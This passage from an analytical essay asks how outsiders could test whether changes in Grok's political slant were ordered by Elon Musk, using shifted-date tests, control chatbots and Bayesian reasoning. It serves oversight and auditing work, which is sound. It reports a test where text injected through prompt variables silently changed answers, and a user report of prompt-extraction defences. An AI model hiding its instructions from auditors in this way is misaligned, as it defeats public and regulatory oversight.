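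Letting the method find the date was a strength, because the researchers could not be accused of hunting for a jump on the day of the endorsement. But the method can't show which of that day's events mattered. On 13 July a gunman also shot at Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, and Musk endorsed him in response. The Republican convention opened two days later, and Joe Biden left the race the following weekend. Public attention to Trump and Musk would have risen sharply even if the algorithm had not changed.

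The comparison with other accounts answers part of this objection. If everyone on X had been reading more about politics, the other political accounts should have gained about as much as Musk did. But the comparison can't correct for extra interest in Musk himself, who had just become one of the main figures in the campaign.

The repost figures also fit the innocent explanation fairly well. If they are averages per post, reposts rose to 3.38 times their old level and views to 2.38 times, so reposts per view rose by about 42 per cent. An algorithm that pushed posts at people who hadn't asked for them would probably have lowered that rate, because the extra viewers would be less keen. The rise suggests that readers had become more enthusiastic, although X could also have become better at finding Musk's admirers.

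Graham and Andrejevic's comparison of Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning accounts is better evidence for a change in the algorithm. After the break, the Republican accounts gained more views than the Democratic ones, but no comparable advantage in likes or reposts. This is roughly what would happen if X had started showing the Republican accounts' posts to more people who were no more inclined to like them, or if people with no great liking for Republicans had gone to those accounts to read about the shooting.

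The study was small, partly because X had ended researchers' free access to its data. *Friends as Sensors* offers some later support, since it found that views of right-leaning posts grew. But that growth came over several months of a campaign, which is a different finding from a jump on one day. Either the algorithm or the audience could have been coming to favour the right, and the growth doesn't connect either change to Musk's endorsement.

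## What evidence would settle a case

Graham and Andrejevic had one jump in engagement and one endorsement to compare. An observer with a longer record of a chatbot's changes and its owner's statements can test whether the two fall close together more often than chance would explain. Proving that the owner ordered a change takes other kinds of evidence, most of which the company holds.

### The shifted-date test

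*Independence tests of general spatial point processes based on characteristic functions* (2026) traces the method to Lotwick and Silverman (1982), who slid one map of points across another to see whether the two were connected. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2025), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, study the version that slides dates instead of maps. Astronomers use it to check whether two gravitational-wave detectors have picked up the same event. For a chatbot, the steps would be:

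1. Before collecting anything, fix the questions, the scoring rule and the size of shift that counts as a change.
2. Fix the match window and the rule for which owner statements are on topic.
3. Ask the questions every day and list every change, whether or not the owner had spoken.
4. Have people who don't know the dates of the changes list every statement that meets the rule.
5. Record the onset of each change as an interval, from the last old answer to the first new one.
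6. Count the changes that follow a qualifying statement within the window.
7. Move all the statement dates by the same random number of days and count again. Repeat this many times, and see how often the shifted dates produce at least as many matches as the real ones.

The questions should include some the owner has no reason to care about. Cen and colleagues separated questions whose answers election news could affect from those whose answers should have stayed the same, because a jump in the second group suggests the system itself changed. Timoneda asked about pineapple on pizza as well as abortion. If Grok's answers changed on media bias but not on pizza or on political subjects Musk ignores, a general update would be a poorer explanation.

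Recording onsets as intervals limits which statements can count as certain matches. Suppose that Grok last gave the old answer at noon on Monday and first gave the new one at noon on Tuesday, and that a match is a statement made within the three days before the change. A statement by Musk is a certain match only if he made it after noon on Saturday and by noon on Monday. If the observer asks Grok only once a week, the interval is longer than the three-day window and no statement can be a certain match. The observer can count certain and possible matches separately and run the test on both.

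*CoinCalc* (Siegmund, Siegmund and Donner, 2016) distinguishes two rates that are easy to confuse: the share of changes that follow a statement, and the share of statements that are followed by a change. News stories about Grok usually give examples of changes that followed a statement. The observer should report both rates, because the second also counts complaints that no change followed.

### Ten changes in a hundred days

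In an invented example, a chatbot's slant changes ten times in 100 days, on days 8, 25, 43, 44, 46, 47, 48, 60, 82 and 95. Its owner makes nine on-topic statements, on days 15, 40, 42, 44, 45, 47, 70, 72 and 74. The exact day each change began is known, and a change counts as a match if the owner made a statement on any of the three days before it.

The five changes from day 43 to day 48 all match, and the other five don't. A change followed five of the nine statements within three days. Of the 100 days, 20 come within three days after a statement, so we would expect about two of the ten changes to match by chance. If the changes were independent of one another, five or more would match by chance only about 3 per cent of the time, which many researchers would call significant.

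The match is less striking under the shifted-date test. With 100 days, the statements have only 100 possible positions, counting the real one, so the observer can try them all. Statements shifted past day 100 continue from day 1.

| Matches | Positions out of 100 | Expected if the changes were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 1 | 40 | 27 |
| 2 | 31 | 30 |
| 3 | 13 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 9 |
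| 5 or more | 7 | 3 |

Seven positions do as well as the real dates, so the p-value is 7 per cent rather than 3. All five matches came from a single run of updates that happened to follow a single burst of posting, so they are closer to one coincidence than five. In two of the seven positions, a different burst, which began on day 70, falls just before the same run of updates.

Moving the whole series of dates keeps the gaps between statements, so an owner who posts in bursts still does so in every comparison. Scattering the nine dates at random would break up most of the bursts, and the comparison would no longer reflect how the owner posts. Fewer days would be close to more than one statement, so the nine statements would cover about 25 of the 100 days instead of 20. Five or more matches would then occur about 10 per cent of the time, making the real record look less unusual than it does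 against the shifted dates. With other dates, scattering could make the record look more unusual instead.

Four of the seven positions are shifts of only one or two days, which hardly separate the statements from the changes. Liang and colleagues consider leaving out such small shifts, but don't show that the test would still control false alarms. In this example, leaving out shifts of up to three days would lower the p-value from 7 to 3 per cent, so the observer has to decide which shifts to leave out before seeing the result. An observer who tests five subjects separately also needs a stricter threshold, such as 1 per cent for each, to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent.

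The test can still go wrong if the statistical behaviour of either series changes during the period. Liang and colleagues compared 100-day stretches of Nvidia's and AMD's share prices from separately chosen dates between 1999 and 2021, so the two should have been unconnected. The test found a connection far too often because prices drift in one direction for long periods. It worked well on daily returns, which don't drift this way. *Revisiting the random shift approach for testing in spatial statistics* (2019) reports a similar problem with maps. Musk's posts about race became much more frequent over the years, so a test of all of them at once could mistake a shared trend for a connection.

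Even a valid result can't rule out a common cause. When Liang and colleagues compared the two companies' share prices from the same 100 days, the test detected a strong connection, probably because news moved the whole market. If news about South Africa prompts both Musk's posts and an employee's edits, the posts and edits will also match more closely on their real dates than on shifted ones.

Collecting ten changes from a single chatbot would also take more than a year at the rate Vasilyev observed, one change per 40 days. A month like July 2025 would supply them faster, but ten changes in one burst are much weaker evidence than ten separate changes.

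### Control chatbots

A control chatbot is one with a different owner that gets the same questions on the same days. Suppose that Grok's average score moves 0.8 points to the right over a month while three control chatbots move 0.3 points in the same direction. That leaves 0.5 points to explain, because something that affected all four chatbots may account for the other 0.3.

The controls need to come from different companies. In Vasilyev's study, the results for Claude Opus 5's two effort settings had a correlation of 0.93, so the two would count as one control. The observer also needs answers from before the change. Fox News reports that when users asked whether Trump was right to authorise the attack on Iran, Grok answered yes, ChatGPT answered no, and Gemini and Claude said the question was too nuanced for a yes or no. Those answers show how the chatbots differed on that question, but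 not whether any of them had changed its slant.

If chatbots from several companies shift at once, an order from one owner is a poor explanation for the shift they share. The cause could be the news, or the study's own software, which may explain the step on 3 September 2024 in both Claude and GPT models. The companies could also have responded separately to the same event. Cen and colleagues suggest that developers reacting to debates or scandals may have caused some of their unexplained shifts. In that case every company acted deliberately, but not because of something Musk said. Even when a shift is shared, Musk could have ordered a further change in the same week.

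The observer can also use a control chatbot to check the matches, by running the shifted-date test on Musk's statements and Claude's changes. Musk can't order changes to Claude, so any excess of matches must come from something else, such as news that affects both companies. If Claude's changes follow his statements as often as Grok's do, the matches with Grok are no evidence of an order.

Comparing Grok with a control chatbot cannot show what an xAI employee would have done without instructions. An order from Musk would affect only Grok, but so would an eager engineer, a scandal about Grok or xAI's own release dates.

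### One case through Bayes' rule

Suppose Grok's answer on one subject has changed, and Musk made a statement on that subject in the three days before. The prior odds that he directed the change are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. If he did direct it, there is a 60 per cent chance that he would have made such a statement in those three days, since owners sometimes give orders without first commenting in public. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for Grok.

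| Chance of a statement if the change was undirected | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Probability of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% (he speaks on the subject every 10 days) | 2.3 | 0.58 to 1 | 37% |
| 3% (every 100 days) | 20 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 30% (every 100 days, with a common cause) | 2.0 | 0.5 to 1 | 33% |

(The 3 per cent is 2.96 before rounding, which makes the result 84 per cent rather than 83.)

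The match is the same in every row. With a common subject, it raises the probability that Musk directed the change from 20 to 37 per cent, so he probably didn't. With a rare subject, he probably did, unless the same news prompted both his remark and the edit. If a shared cause makes a statement ten times as likely before an undirected change, the match loses almost all its value as evidence.

The 60 per cent figure matters less. For the rare subject without a common cause, raising it to 90 per cent gives a probability of 88 per cent, and lowering it to 30 per cent gives 72 per cent. An investigator should therefore spend more effort finding out what happens when the owner gives no order than guessing how he behaves when he gives one.

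If Musk had said nothing relevant in those three days, the probability that he directed the change would fall from 20 per cent to about 12 for the common subject and 9 for the rare one. A critic who counts matches as evidence that he directed such changes therefore has to count silences as evidence that he didn't.

### Evidence beyond the dates

The wording of a dated edit is the weakest of the better kinds of evidence, and the easiest to get. A rare phrase that appears in both a complaint and an edit links them more strongly than a common one, but an employee could have read Musk's complaint and used the phrase without being told to.

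The wording of a system prompt can prove more about the company than about its owner. In a case before the High Court in London, lawyers for Asato, a British lawmaker suing xAI over sexualised images, allege that Grok's system prompt told the model there were "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content", according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026). If they are right about the text, they can show what xAI told the model without showing who at xAI wrote it. Somebody who accuses Musk personally would need to show who wrote it.

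Who wrote the edit is better evidence of intent than its wording. If Musk wrote it himself, the question is settled. If an engineer wrote it, there is at least somebody to ask, although a name alone wouldn't show whether that person had instructions.

Repeated reversals on request would be stronger evidence still, and outsiders could observe them. Suppose Musk asks for an answer to change and it changes by the next morning, then he complains that the new one goes too far and it changes back. If each match between request and change had a 3 per cent chance of happening by luck, three out of three would happen about once in 37,000 tries. Eager employees could still make all three changes without an order. But by the third time Musk would know what effect his posts had, and a fourth post would be hard to distinguish from an instruction.

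Testimony from the people who made the edits can show whether the owner ordered a change or staff guessed what the owner wanted, which timing alone can't show. It may also suggest that the owner wasn't responsible. Devin Kim, an engineer who joined xAI in 2024, claims in a 2026 lawsuit that the company fired him for raising concerns about safety and bias. According to Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?*, he alleges that xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba systematically overrode Musk's directives. If that is true, xAI's staff didn't always do what Musk wanted, which is a reason to be more careful about attributing changes to him.

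Kim's claims call for caution because he is seeking damages and the directives in question concerned safety procedures rather than Grok's slant. Neither xAI nor SpaceX had formally commented when the report appeared. But Kim also says in the suit that he worked to re-evaluate Grok's political bias after the posts about Hitler. If xAI kept those results, they could show how Grok's answers had changed, which outsiders have had to reconstruct by replaying old prompts, and what the company knew about the change.

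Internal messages from the time are the best evidence, because nobody wrote them with a later dispute in mind. A dated message in which Musk told staff how Grok should answer a question would prove that he gave an order, even if the change took a month and matched nothing he had said in public. Journalists can sometimes obtain such material. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* drew on internal documents and former staff to investigate Grok's sexualised images. Finding no message proves less, because Musk could have given the order aloud.

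Without any of these, outsiders would need an event that stopped Musk from ordering changes and altered nothing else, similar to the two-day reporting rule for option grants. A long absence from xAI might come close.

### What a published prompt leaves out

A prompt template can contain variables, which are named blanks that the company's code fills in each time somebody asks a question. In a test by Recombine AI, text inserted through a variable changed the answers while the published prompt stayed the same, so comparing published versions would not have revealed the cause.

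The test shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that xAI has ever done it on purpose. xAI has said, however, that its July 2025 code update also changed Grok's instructions without an edit to the published prompt.

The shifted-date test is weaker if the observer takes the list of changes from a public repository. The list will miss any text inserted through a variable, and the observer may match a statement to a harmless published edit made on the same day. Asking the chatbot the same questions every day avoids this problem because it detects changes in the answers whatever their source. It can't show the inserted text itself, though, which an accuser would most want to read.

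A company may also publish the system prompt for one version of a chatbot but not another, so a published prompt is weak evidence about other versions. Gruber (2025) relays an anonymous user's report that Grok 4 Heavy, the version on xAI's $300-a-month plan, had measures to stop it from revealing its system prompt, while the regular Grok 4 did not.

### Records that would make the tests possible

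The most useful record would be a log of every change to the live service, with the time it took effect. It would have to cover the model, the prompt, the code and variables that fill in the prompt, the search tools, the routing and the filters. For each change, the log would list who requested, made and approved it, and link to the request.

xAI can evidently produce parts of such a log, because it gave times for both the May 2025 edit and the July code update. In neither case did it publish the name of the person who made the change, or say whether anybody had asked for it.

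Some of this evidence could stay private. Outside auditors could read names and messages in confidence, and could keep access to old models after the company withdraws them. A company that wants to keep its prompt secret could publish a fingerprint of it, a short string of characters computed from the text that changes if the text does. Outsiders could then date each edit without reading it. The company would have to publish separate fingerprints for the template, the code and any fixed text that goes into the variables, or a change like the one in Recombine AI's test would still go unnoticed.

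Existing commitments fall well short of this. After the May 2025 incident, xAI promised to update its published prompts regularly, according to the Future of Life Institute. The promise is voluntary and covers the prompt's text, but not its author, the model or the routing. In July 2025, several of xAI's rivals didn't publish their prompts at all.

The law doesn't appear to fill the gap. Timoneda wrote in 2026 that the political content of these systems is "currently subject to no external check". Lawsuits can bring out some records, but only about the matter in dispute. Asato is asking for an order under Britain's Data Protection Act that would make xAI delete the images of her and prevent new ones. A user who suspects that Grok's political slant has changed has no comparable personal data on which to base a claim.

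AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* recommends that AI companies publish their prompts and that governments consider requiring it. It argues that a rule in any one large market would be enough, because a prompt published there would be visible everywhere. That is probably true of prompts, but it is less likely to be true of the names and messages that would show who ordered a change, because a company could give those only to one country's regulator.
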